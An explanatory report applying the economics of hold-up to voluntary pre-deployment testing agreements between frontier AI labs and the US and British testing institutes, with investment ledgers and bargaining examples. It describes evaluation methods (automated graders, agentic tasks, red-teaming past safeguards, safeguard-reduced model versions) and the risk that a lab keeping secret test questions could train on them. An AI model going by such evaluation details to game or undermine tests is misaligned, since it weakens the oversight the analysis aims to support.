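# Hold-up risk in voluntary pre-deployment testing agreements between AI labs and governments

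## What the testing agreements are and what hold-up means

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model by outsiders before its developer releases it. In the United States and Britain, government institutes test some frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them, usually called labs. Both sides make investments they cannot easily recover. A lab provides an unreleased model and time in its launch schedule, while a government hires scarce specialists and builds tests. Once a party has invested heavily and has little to gain from leaving, its partner can ask for better terms. Economists call this problem hold-up, an idea they developed using examples such as printing presses and car bodies.

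### Who tests, and whom

Britain started first, founding its AI Safety Institute in 2023 (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and usually called UK AISI under either name). The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates its first evaluations to November 2023, when governments and labs reached an agreement on testing at Bletchley Park. By May 2024, UK AISI had reported testing one frontier model before release. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), put the number of models tested so far at more than 30. He also listed a new research partnership with Google DeepMind and memoranda of understanding between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, each including a commitment to work with the institute.

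The American counterpart has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced its first agreements, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the labs would also research together how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the labs.

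After the administration changed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, as MeriTalk reported. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift of focus towards the potential of commercial AI, while the evaluation of safety and vulnerabilities continued. In September 2026, a presidential order told all federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) found that some agencies were still not following the order in December. The center's third name came after the order. By late October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) was calling it the "recently renamed" Center for Advancing Innovation and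 Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate, set out on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The page names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The largest expansion came on 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the American total to five labs. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told the news site Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S.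 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Axios also noted that CAISI had a new director, Chris Fall. His predecessor, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, had reportedly lost the post after four days.

CAISI said in the same announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total may include tests done after release, since the preceding sentence in the announcement covers those too, and CAISI did not say how many of each it had done. Britain's count of 30 models has the same ambiguity.

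### What a test consists of

The fullest public description of the work is the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its current name. Testers combine several methods. In the cheapest, the model answers a set of questions and a second language model grades the answers against an expert-written rubric. A recent American example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built in partnership with the US centre. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the questions had to be new to every model, since models learn tests that circulate widely.

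Testers also run the model as an agent, with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps on a task such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists test how much harmful help they can get from the model and whether its safeguards work. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and how well they do it with ordinary tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and need careful design, and the institute did not think it practical to run them in every area of concern.

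Time is the scarce resource in these tests. A light, automated round takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. A standard round with manual work takes one to two weeks, and the deepest rounds can take several weeks. The institute planned to start light and go deeper only when the lighter tests found something concerning or surprising. So nobody knows on the first day how long a test will take, and the models that look most worrying need the longest. The institute named doing rigorous work on tight timelines, especially before release, as a key challenge.

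What the testers receive matters as much as how long they have it. Labs normally ship a model with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Testers have to get past these to learn what the model can do without them, and NIST says that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Labs would not sell these versions to anyone. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

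### What "voluntary" means

No American or British statute required these labs to submit their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding either. A bad test result does not stop a launch. The Next Web reported that the May 2026 arrangement had no statutory basis and gave the government no power to block a release. A June 2026 executive order has since led to a voluntary White House framework for testing models' hacking capabilities, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered in August.

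In July 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States gets models before release because a statute requires it (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He said Britain was the only other country with pre-release access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had this access because the institute was good at the work. He was defending a policy he runs, so his praise for the institute deserves some skepticism, but his concessions are more credible. He called the access "very tenuous" and agreed with an MP that Britain could not stop a model from being released. He did not rule out legislation. In August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) found the regime still voluntary.

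Either side can therefore leave the agreement. According to the economics of hold-up, this freedom puts a party that has already invested in the arrangement at risk of being exploited by the other.

### Hold-up

Suppose a toolmaker builds a machine that is useful only for one customer's product. The toolmaker could have turned the job down before building it. A month after the first parts are delivered, the customer says that business is poor and the price must fall by a third. The toolmaker has already paid for the machine and would get little for it as scrap, so accepting any price above the running costs is better than refusing. The toolmaker agrees to the cut and never recovers the cost of the machine.

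The classic analysis of the hold-up problem is Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). Oliver Williamson built it into a general theory of contracting in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He stressed that a deal changes once the parties have invested in it. Many bidders may compete for a contract at the start, but a few years later the winner and the customer cannot easily replace each other. Klein and colleagues credit the term to Victor Goldberg, who wrote in 1976 of a "hold up" problem in connection with government regulation. In *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988), Klein used "hold-up" for what the 1978 paper had called the appropriation of quasi-rents.

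Klein and colleagues explain that last term with a printing press. Party A installs a press for publisher B, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs A $1,500 a day, and the purchase price, spread over the life of the press, comes to another $4,000 a day, so A breaks even. A second publisher, C, would pay at most $3,500 a day. If A moved the press elsewhere, it would be worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day. After the press is installed, B says it will pay only $4,000 a day.

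| What A does with the press | Daily payment | Left after running costs | Result against the $4,000 cost of the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints for B at the agreed price | $5,500 | $4,000 | Breaks even |
| Prints for B at the reduced price | $4,000 | $2,500 | Loses $1,500 |
| Prints for C | $3,500 | $2,000 | Loses $2,000 |
| Moves the press elsewhere | n/a | $1,000 | Loses $3,000 |

A loses money at the new price but accepts it because every option in the rows below is worse. B could push the price almost to $3,500 before A switched to C.

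The table illustrates most of the vocabulary. The press is a *relationship-specific investment*, meaning spending that is worth more with this partner than with any other. A's *outside option* is what it gets if it walks away from B, which is the $2,000 a day it would clear by printing for C. The *quasi-rent* is the value of the sunk investment inside the relationship minus its value in the next best use. Here it is $4,000 minus $2,000, or $2,000 a day, and this is the most A can lose to hold-up. Klein and colleagues use the term slightly more broadly. They measure the quasi-rent against moving the press away, which gives $3,000, and call the $2,000 the "appropriable" part, which is the figure that matters for bargaining. If C did not exist, the next best use would be moving the press, and the whole $3,000 would be at risk.

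B has this power because the press is bolted to the floor. B does not have to be a monopolist, and many publishers and printers may have been competing when A and B signed.

A can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that misses a morning permanently loses that morning's sales, so A could claim a breakdown, or unusually high maintenance costs, and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not, because books can be printed later and on a press anywhere in the country. Dependence that comes from timing is called *temporal specificity*. A good contract does not remove it, because even where a court would side with the publisher, the losses during the case may be large enough that paying A is cheaper.

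An *incomplete contract* leaves some future situations unsettled, or settles them in terms no court can verify. Klein and colleagues thought incomplete contracts were almost unavoidable, because the parties do not know every contingency and cannot easily write them all down. An agreement about testing models that do not exist yet is an extreme case. NIST says the drafters of the May 2026 agreements left room to respond quickly to advances in AI. This flexibility is sensible, but it means the parties will settle important questions later, when one of them may be in a weaker position than when it signed.

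Hold-up can harm outsiders as well as the two parties, because parties who expect it change how they invest. Klein and colleagues point out that a publisher who fears hold-up by the press owner will keep standby facilities that would otherwise be a waste, and that both sides will avoid specialised investments so as not to get locked in. By the same reasoning, an AI tester who expects to lose access would stick to generic tests that run on any model and skip the laborious work of drawing out what one particular model can do. A lab that expects trouble would offer a more limited version for fewer days. The public would then get a worse test even if neither side had held up the other.

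### Four conditions

Hold-up needs four things to be present together.

1. *A sunk cost.* One party has already spent money, time or secrets that it cannot recover by leaving. A promise to spend next year gives a partner nothing to exploit, because the promiser can still decline.
2. *A poor alternative use.* What the party bought is worth much less outside the relationship. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open-source and works across models, so losing one lab would not strand it. Weeks of work on the quirks of a single unreleased model are another matter.
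3. *Terms left open.* The agreement does not settle the point in dispute, or settles it in a way that nobody can enforce.
4. *A chance to renegotiate.* The partner can reopen the terms after the spending and before the benefit has arrived.

The threat fails if any one of the conditions is missing. The book publisher's printer has sunk as much money into machinery as the newspaper's printer, but it has other customers, so the second condition is not met.

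Klein and colleagues call a failure to honour a contract "opportunistic" only if the other side did not anticipate it. If A had foreseen B's demand, it would have charged more at the outset or bought a cheaper press, and the later cut would be part of the bargain. Hold-up in the strict sense therefore means getting better terms than the parties expected when they made the investment. A lab that signed in August 2024, ten weeks before a presidential election, had little reason to assume that the terms would not change.

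The renegotiation of the 2024 agreements clearly met the third and fourth conditions for hold-up, since the memoranda were not binding and the government reopened them. Both labs had presumably put some effort into working with the institute by then. But NIST's announcement gives the reason for the changes but not their content, and it is ordinary for a new administration to rewrite its predecessor's agreements to match its own policy. The announcement shows that the terms can change, but nothing in it indicates that Commerce used the labs' earlier effort as leverage or that the labs ended up worse off.

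### Bargaining without a price

The testing agreements are an odd fit for this theory in one respect. The press owner and the publisher bargain over a daily price, but NIST's announcements mention no fee in either direction, so the labs and the government have no price to reopen and bargain over other things.

*Access terms* set which version of the model the testers get, whether it has safeguards, how long they can test it, what logs they get, and what they may publish. The MP Charlie Maynard raised two such points with Narayan in July 2026. He said UK AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results from a compressed testing window for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered the Business and Trade Committee more detail, but he did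 not address the point about time. The exchange doesn't reveal why the window was short. The launch calendar may have been busy, or the lab may have given as little time as it could, and outsiders can't tell which.

A lab is vulnerable to hold-up just before a release, when a tester's request for another two weeks would be expensive to grant, whether or not anyone means it as a threat. Publication can help or hurt the lab, which would like to tell customers that a government has tested its model but would not want an unflattering report to appear on launch day. The British government has kept much of this private. In January 2026, an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had received Google's Gemini 3. The government replied that it does not give a running commentary on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's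 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Another item is government favour, which is the hardest to specify. A publisher is only a customer, but a government also buys software, writes rules and decides what may leave the country. The Commerce Department, which houses the American testing centre, also administers export controls and applied them to AI models in June 2026. MeriTalk discussed the May 2026 agreements alongside recent Pentagon deals with large technology firms. A lab may cooperate with testers because it hopes for goodwill elsewhere in the same government or fears losing it, and no memorandum would record that motive.

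Without a price, hold-up is harder to measure and much harder to notice. The quasi-rent still exists, but one has to estimate it in weeks of delay, staff time and exposed secrets, which the two sides value differently. If a publisher cuts the rate from $5,500 to $4,000, the change appears on an invoice, whereas a lab that cuts a test from three weeks to one can attribute the change to scheduling.

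The classic remedy for hold-up, putting both assets under one owner, is also out of reach. Klein and colleagues predicted that parties would tend to choose common ownership over contracts as their investments grew more specialised, as newspapers did with their presses. A government could do this only by nationalising a lab or running its own, and it would then be testing its own product. The remaining options are better agreements and better institutions around them.

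Anyone who has to draft, sign or judge such an agreement can work through it in steps. The first is to list what each side has sunk into the arrangement and what it would be worth elsewhere. The second is to compare the outside options, which show who can press whom and for how much. The third is to check what the agreement fixes and what anyone could enforce. The fourth is to review the record from 2024 to 2026 with some suspicion, because several kinds of political pressure resemble hold-up but call for different treatment. All four steps are needed before choosing contract terms, judging whether the wish to deal again already deters both sides from hold-up, and deciding how far to cut dependence with reusable tools and additional testers. The last choice is whether to replace voluntary access with a law, and how such a law would bind the government as well as the labs.

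## Listing the investments on each side and what they are worth elsewhere

A ledger for judging hold-up risk lists each thing that a party bought, built or gave away for the sake of the agreement, along with its cost, its lead time and an estimate of what it would be worth if the partner left. The accounts department can supply the costs, but estimating value elsewhere takes judgment. Costs alone overstate the risk, because a large outlay that keeps its value gives the partner no leverage. For example, the UK AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million a year, but no single lab could strand anything like that much spending by walking away, since the institute would still have its staff, its software and the other labs' models.

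### Why assets get stuck

Williamson sorted specific assets into four main types, according to what ties them to a partner.

*Site specificity* comes from location. A power station at the mouth of a coal mine saves on transport only while that mine supplies it. *Physical specificity* comes from design, as with a die that stamps body panels for one model of car. *Human specificity* comes from learning on the job, when the skills are useful to one employer or customer and to few others. *Dedicated assets* are general-purpose capacity that a supplier added because one large customer promised to buy. Other customers could use what the machines produce, but if the large one leaves, the rest do not order enough to keep the machines in use.

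A drafter can use an item's type to decide what to ask about it, such as where a secure room is located or what a piece of software connects to.

### What governments buy

Most of the money goes to staff. The think tank IFP estimated the cost of the American centre's duties, putting each technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including $195,200 in salary. Doing everything set out for the centre in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million a year. Based on IFP's ratios, about three-quarters of this would go to staff and about 7% to computing.

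The centre has far less than that. For fiscal 2026 it had about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Comparisons with Britain differ because not all of them count the loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) counted only the $10 million and put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* included the loan and found that UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. At IFP's rate, $10 million pays for 28 technical employees, compared with more than 100 at UK AISI, and leaves almost nothing for computers.

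Both budgets may grow. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the American centre in fiscal 2027. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI another £120 million but did not specify the period it covers.

Little of what a government spends on staff ties it to a particular lab. A chemist who can judge whether a model's recipe for a toxic compound would work can do so for any lab's model. A government is more likely to lose that chemist to a better-paid job than to a broken agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, called technical staff UK AISI's most critical asset and noted that it recruits them on lower salaries than private firms pay. The American centre is more exposed to losing staff. ABC News reported that it had seen departures and had no permanent leader after Chris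 Fall resigned as director within a few months. According to NIST (2026), neither the team that assesses frontier models nor the team that manages the agreements with labs was hiring at the end of September.

Private question sets take a long time to build. Scale AI and the American centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and Scale unveiled the partnership's first product, the DualChem chemistry test, in October 2026. Some of those 20 months may have gone to other work, but experts had to write the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge had to check them. The finished test is easy to reuse. FedScoop reported that Scale had already run DualChem on about 30 frontier models.

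Unlike a printing press, a question set works only while it stays secret, and the government has to send the questions to a lab's own servers to test a model that runs there. A lab that kept them could train its next model on the answers. Scale says it holds the data out, but an agreement also needs to cover what the lab may log. If that lab left on bad terms, the government would have reason to distrust its later scores on the same questions, although the set would still work on other labs' models.

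IFP expects a test suite to run for many years before it needs major updates, which seems optimistic. The best models answered about 67% of DualChem's questions correctly at its launch, which doesn't leave much room to measure further improvement. Once every new model passes a test, it has lost most of its value, whether or not the labs keep cooperating.

The software that runs the tests consists of a general part and an adapter. The general part, such as UK AISI's Inspect, is not tied to any one lab. The adapter connects it to one lab's internal interface, which has its own formats for logs, tools and permissions. The adapter is physically specific in Williamson's sense, and it is almost the only item in a testing institute that resembles the carmaker's die.

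Secure facilities are rooms and computers that a government has approved for classified work. A government can use a secure room in its own building to test one lab's model and then another's. The room is therefore not site-specific in Williamson's sense, which is about being next door to a partner, even though it is slow to build and hard to sell. It would become site-specific if the government built it on a lab's campus, and a drafter considering that proposal should ask who keeps the room afterwards.

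Computing is also easy to redeploy. UK AISI has priority access to public machines worth more than £1.5 billion, which other British researchers would gladly use instead. The American share of spending may be too low, though. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If that is right, computing will make up a growing share of the investments, and a government could then end up accepting computing from the labs it tests.

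Britain has already accepted a similar arrangement outside its testing regime. Its planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company's credits can be spent only on its own models. If the credits were withdrawn, the government would lose nothing it had paid for, but it would by then have hired people and designed experiments around those models. The sunk investment is whatever part of the £100 million depends on the credits. Google DeepMind is also a partner, which gives the lab an alternative.

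The government's last investment is knowledge of one lab's systems. IFP points out that models perform very differently depending on their scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and guides it through a task, so testers have to experiment to find the setup in which a model performs best. Testers also read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem or found the answer by brute force. Some of this knowledge carries over to the next model, but much of it does not, especially the details of how to get past one lab's safeguards.

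When testers report such a weakness, the lab gets most of the direct benefit, because it can fix its product. Economists call an investment that directly benefits the other party a *cooperative investment*. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, and none from the American centre. UK AISI cannot take those findings to another customer. Giving them away serves its public purpose, but the weeks its testers spent on them should still be counted as an investment.

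### Clearances

Classified testing adds a delay that money does little to shorten, because government testers need personnel clearances, and so do lab employees who work inside the classified setting or read classified results. A lab without cleared staff could hand over its model without being able to learn everything the testers found.

A company also needs a *facility clearance*, an official decision that the company itself may have access to classified information. To get one, it needs a sponsor, which must be a government contracting office or a prime contractor that is already cleared, according to ISI Defense's *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck*. The sponsor must show a genuine need for classified access. *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023), from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets companies and people, reported a 53%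 rejection rate for sponsorship packages. On average, a package went through the process almost twice.

DCSA says it cannot give a timeline for a facility clearance, and *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers, found no official average in any agency, audit or budget document. DCSA (2026) aims to complete vetting within 14 days in 90% of cases. The vetting includes checks for foreign ownership, control or influence, which may matter to a lab with investors abroad. The 14 days begin when the agency receives the package, so they exclude the months a lab may spend finding a sponsor and filling in forms.

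For people there are firmer numbers. ClearanceJobs reported these averages for American defence-industry applicants in 2026:

| First clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Some published figures are lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gave 60 days for Top Secret investigations and 40 for Secret ones, but it counted only the fastest 90% of cases and only the investigation stage. Older figures are even less reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found errors in 86% of the timeliness data it analysed, and concluded that much of what officials had told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. A planner should use the longest figures and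 should not assume they will fall soon, because the backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter of the fiscal year.

Government bodies face the same wait for clearances. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). About 80% of federal recruits can start on a preliminary decision, according to incomplete data from the Performance Accountability Council, so the delay mainly affects classified work. These figures are all American, and a British drafter would need current ones from the British vetting service.

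A security clearance transfers easily. An organisation within the Department of War (the Pentagon) takes about two days to accept a worker whom another part of the department has already vetted. So if a lab leaves a testing agreement, the eight months that a government spent clearing a chemist are not wasted, because the chemist can use the clearance in other work.

A lab's clearances are less secure, because they depend on a government's continuing need for the lab to have them. If the lab also has classified contracts with the Pentagon, it has another sponsor, so it would keep its clearances after a quarrel with the testing centre. If testing is its only classified work, the same quarrel could remove the justification for all of them. Two labs can therefore pay the same amount for clearances and have very different sums at risk. In the ledger, the name of the sponsor and a list of other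 agencies that could take over sponsorship matter more than the cost of a clearance.

### What labs put in

A lab has to fill in most of its own side from its internal accounts. The items are easy enough to name.

The lab's first investment is a version of the model with safeguards reduced or removed. To make one, a lab can switch off the filters around the model or train a copy that doesn't refuse requests. Labs want such versions for their own tests of dangerous abilities, so most of the engineering keeps its value if the government leaves the agreement. The extra cost is in letting outsiders use the model safely, which takes access controls, monitoring and staff to oversee both. The lab could reuse much of that for another outside tester.

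Putting a model on a classified network is a bigger job. The machines there have no ordinary connection to the lab's servers, so the lab has to install a separate copy on approved hardware, secure it, and repeat the work for each new version. No commercial customer would pay for this, but other agencies might. The May 2026 agreements allow for classified testing, but that doesn't mean all five labs have built such a deployment, so a drafter should ask whether a lab has one before assuming that the cost exists.

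Engineers' time is hard to value because the people who can explain a new model to testers are often the people trying to finish it. Their salary is a poor measure, since losing a senior engineer for a week sets a lab back far more just before a release than in a quiet month. The lab cannot recover the hours, although documentation that the engineers write for one tester may help another.

The list should also include release dates. A lab that allows two weeks for testing may have planned its marketing, computing capacity and promises to customers around the day testing is due to end. This dependence on timing is called temporal specificity, and the lab should record it as a cost per day of delay, along with the date from which that cost applies.

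The last investment to list is the confidential information a lab shares with testers. UK AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to labs' development approaches. A lab may also reveal what an unreleased model can do, where its safeguards are weak and when it plans to launch. None of Williamson's four types fits this well. Unlike the owner of a printing press, who can move it elsewhere, a lab that ends an agreement can't take back what the testers have learned. But disclosure does the lab little harm if the testers don't pass the information on. The list should therefore record how much damage a leak would do and how likely one is. Both depend on who has access, so five named evaluators are a smaller risk than an interagency group with a changing membership.

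### How much value survives

Most of the government's items are not highly specific, even though they are expensive, secret and slow to build. IFP's $84 million budget allots $24.6 million to developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million to monitoring the field and running the tests. Work on one lab's model falls mainly under the second heading, which also covers tests of foreign and open models.

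Suppose four people spend six weeks connecting the test software to one lab's interface and learning how its new model behaves. At $350,000 a year each, this costs about $160,000. If the lab then leaves, and a quarter of their work helps with another lab's model, the government has lost about $120,000, or just over 1% of the American centre's yearly appropriation. The six weeks and the quarter are guesses, but even twice this loss would be small.

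However, cost is a poor measure of value here. The government wants test results for what they reveal about a particular model. If one lab leaves, the government's testers can spend extra weeks on the remaining labs' models. But they will usually learn less from a second look at a familiar model than from a first look at an unfamiliar one, and no other company can supply the missing model. Each chemist and computer can work on any lab's model, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, so the testing capacity as a whole is a dedicated asset.

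Reuse across labs also fails to protect a government when the labs leave together. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked frontier labs to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Hiring a chemist who can serve five labs offers no protection if one request from Washington can remove several of them. A government should therefore estimate what each item would be worth if one lab left and what it would be worth if all of them did. The second figure is still above zero, because testers can work on open models, which anyone can download, and on models that are already public.

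Labs also need two estimates of what each investment would be worth, one if they lose the testing centre and one if they lose the whole government. A classified deployment may survive a break with CAISI if the Pentagon wants it, but it would be nearly worthless if the whole government stopped working with the lab.

The table rates each item by how much of its value depends on one partner, which is a single lab for a government and a single testing centre for a lab. An item with a high rating would lose most of its value without that partner. The ratings are judgments that a drafter should adjust to the case. "To fill in" marks a figure that must come from a party's own accounts or suppliers.

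| Item | Type | Cost and lead time | Specificity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government** | | | | |
| Secure rooms and classified computers | Site | To fill in | Low | The same room can serve every lab, unless it stands on one lab's campus |
| Cleared specialists | Human | About $350,000 a year each in the US; 197 to 243 days to clear, on industry averages | Low | Skills and clearance carry over to other labs' models |
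| Private question sets | Physical | DualChem appeared 20 months after the partnership began; cost to fill in | Low to medium | They work on any model, but a lab that keeps the questions can spoil its own later results |
| Adapter for one lab's interface | Physical | Weeks of staff time; exact cost to fill in | High | It connects to nothing else |
| Computing | Dedicated | About 7% of IFP's proposed budget; UK AISI shares machines worth over £1.5 billion | Low | Other researchers can use it |
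| Work that relies on a lab's model credits | Physical | Up to £200 million in credits for Britain's biosecurity lab; cost of the dependent work to fill in | High | Credits buy only the giver's models |
| Knowledge of one lab's models and safeguards | Human | About $160,000 in the example above | High | Other labs' models behave differently, and a new version dates the knowledge |
| Testing capacity as a whole | Dedicated | About $15 million in the US for fiscal 2026; £66 million a year in Britain | Medium | It suits any frontier model, but few labs make them |
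| **Lab** | | | | |
| Version without safeguards | Physical | To fill in | Low | The lab needs one for its own tests |
| Deployment on a classified network | Physical | To fill in | Medium | Other agencies could use it, but commercial customers could not |
| Facility clearance | Dedicated | No official average; the target is 14 days from receipt for 90% of cases | Low with a second sponsor, high without | It rests on a government's need for the lab's classified work |
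| Staff clearances | Human | 197 days for Secret, 243 for Top Secret | Low with a second sponsor, high without | They move easily between classified jobs, but the lab must have such jobs |
| Engineers' time | Human | To fill in | Medium | The hours are gone, but some documentation is reusable |
| Release date built around testing | Temporal | Cost per day of delay, to fill in | High until launch | Another tester could not start over in time |
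| Secrets | None fits | Possible damage and its likelihood, to fill in | High | The lab cannot take them back |

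## Working out who can hold up whom, and for how much

The ledger gives a rough estimate of each side's quasi-rent, which is the most its partner can take. The partner usually takes less, because it would also lose something if the deal collapsed. To estimate the likely amount, economists ask what each side would get without a deal and how the two would divide the gain from one.

### Why an investor who expects hold-up spends too little

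Grossman and Hart (1986) give the standard form of the argument in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. Two managers sign a contract, and each then invests in the relationship. Later they make the production decisions that determine what the investments yield. The contract is incomplete because it specifies neither the investments nor the production decisions. The managers bargain over the production decisions when they are due, and by then both know what needs doing.

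Call the cost of an investment *c*, its value if the two sides cooperate *v*, and its value to the investor if they don't *w*. Suppose the partner gets nothing without a deal. By the time the bargaining starts, the investor has spent *c* and cannot get it back, so *c* no longer affects what either side will accept. The investor can get *w* alone and won't take less. Cooperation adds *v* − *w*, and if the investor's share of this is *s*, it ends up with:

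*w* + *s*(*v* − *w*)

The two sides together gain from the investment whenever *v* exceeds *c*. But the investor will make it only if the expression above exceeds *c*, and that expression is smaller than *v* unless the investor keeps the whole gain. Some worthwhile investments therefore never happen, because the investor would bear the entire cost and receive only part of the benefit.

Grossman and Hart assume that the parties split the gains from bargaining equally. An investor who expects this gives half the weight in its decision to how the investment would perform if the talks failed, even though in the model the parties always reach an efficient deal. All the harm therefore comes from their earlier choices about what to invest in.

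Suppose a government is considering tests tailored to one lab's models. In units of $10,000, the tests would cost 16 to build and be worth 24 if the lab cooperates. If it doesn't, the government could salvage parts worth 4 for use on other models. The 16 matches the earlier example of four testers working for six weeks, and the 4 is the quarter of their work that carries over, but the 24 is invented.

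These tests are worth building, since they would create 8 more than the 16 they cost. Once they exist, however, the lab can ask for something in return for access. The government would get 4 without a deal, and cooperation adds 20, which the two sides split equally. The government therefore ends up with 4 + 10 = 14, which is 2 less than it spent. If it foresees this, it does not build the tests.

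In that case no hold-up takes place, and an auditor would find nothing except the absence of some tests.

A government can also build only part of a test suite. Suppose the suite has four parts costing 4 each. With the lab's cooperation, the first is worth 9 and the others are worth 5 each, while any of them is worth 1 elsewhere. The totals are the same as before. After bargaining, the government would get 5 from the first part but only 3 from each of the others, which is less than they cost, so it would build only the first. It would then have a working test and a result to announce, and outsiders could not easily tell that three worthwhile parts were missing.

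An investor does worse still if more people have to agree. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, illustrate this with a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree. A three-way split gives the chef 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer to agree, because the skipper is easy to replace. The chef then gets 120, which covers his cost, so he learns the cuisine. The skipper's work is equally useful in both cases, and he gets a third in the first only because he can deny the chef access to the yacht.

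A British tester may also need the consent of more than one party, as it did in September 2026, when the White House asked labs to withhold models. If such requests became routine, Britain would in effect share the gains from each test with a lab and the US government. The table shows how this and other changes would affect the invented example.

| Case | Value elsewhere | Government's share of the gain | Government receives | After paying 16 |
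|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 1/2 | 14 | −2 |
| A third party must also agree | 4 | 1/3 | 10.7 | −5.3 |
| The tests partly suit another lab | 10 | 1/2 | 17 | +1 |
| The government bargains better | 4 | 7/10 | 18 | +2 |

The government breaks even if the tests are worth 8 elsewhere, or if it keeps 60% of the gain. A drafter who cannot estimate either number can still ask whether the government is likely to gain or lose from the project.

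### How a lab takes its share without money

The lab in this example cannot bill the government for 10, so it has to take its share through the access terms. It might offer the model for one week instead of three, withhold the version without safeguards, supply fewer logs, or ask for a veto over what the testers publish. These terms save the lab engineering time or spare it embarrassment, but they make the tests less useful.

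Taking a share this way can also reduce the total value. In Grossman and Hart's model, a party can sell its right to make a decision, so the two sides choose the arrangement that creates the most value and divide that value in money. Suppose that cutting the test from three weeks to one leaves the lab better off by 3 and the government worse off by 10. If the government could pay the lab, it would pay between 3 and 10 to keep the full three weeks, and both would be better off. If it can't, the lab cuts the test and the total value falls by 7. Clearances or classified threat information might work in place of money, but only if the lab wants them.

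A publication veto is harder to value because its effect depends on the test results. The government loses nothing if they are reassuring, but if they are not, the veto removes most of the public benefit, leaving only what the testers can achieve by advising the lab in private. A government that intends to warn the public should therefore value a veto based on the worst result it might want to publish.

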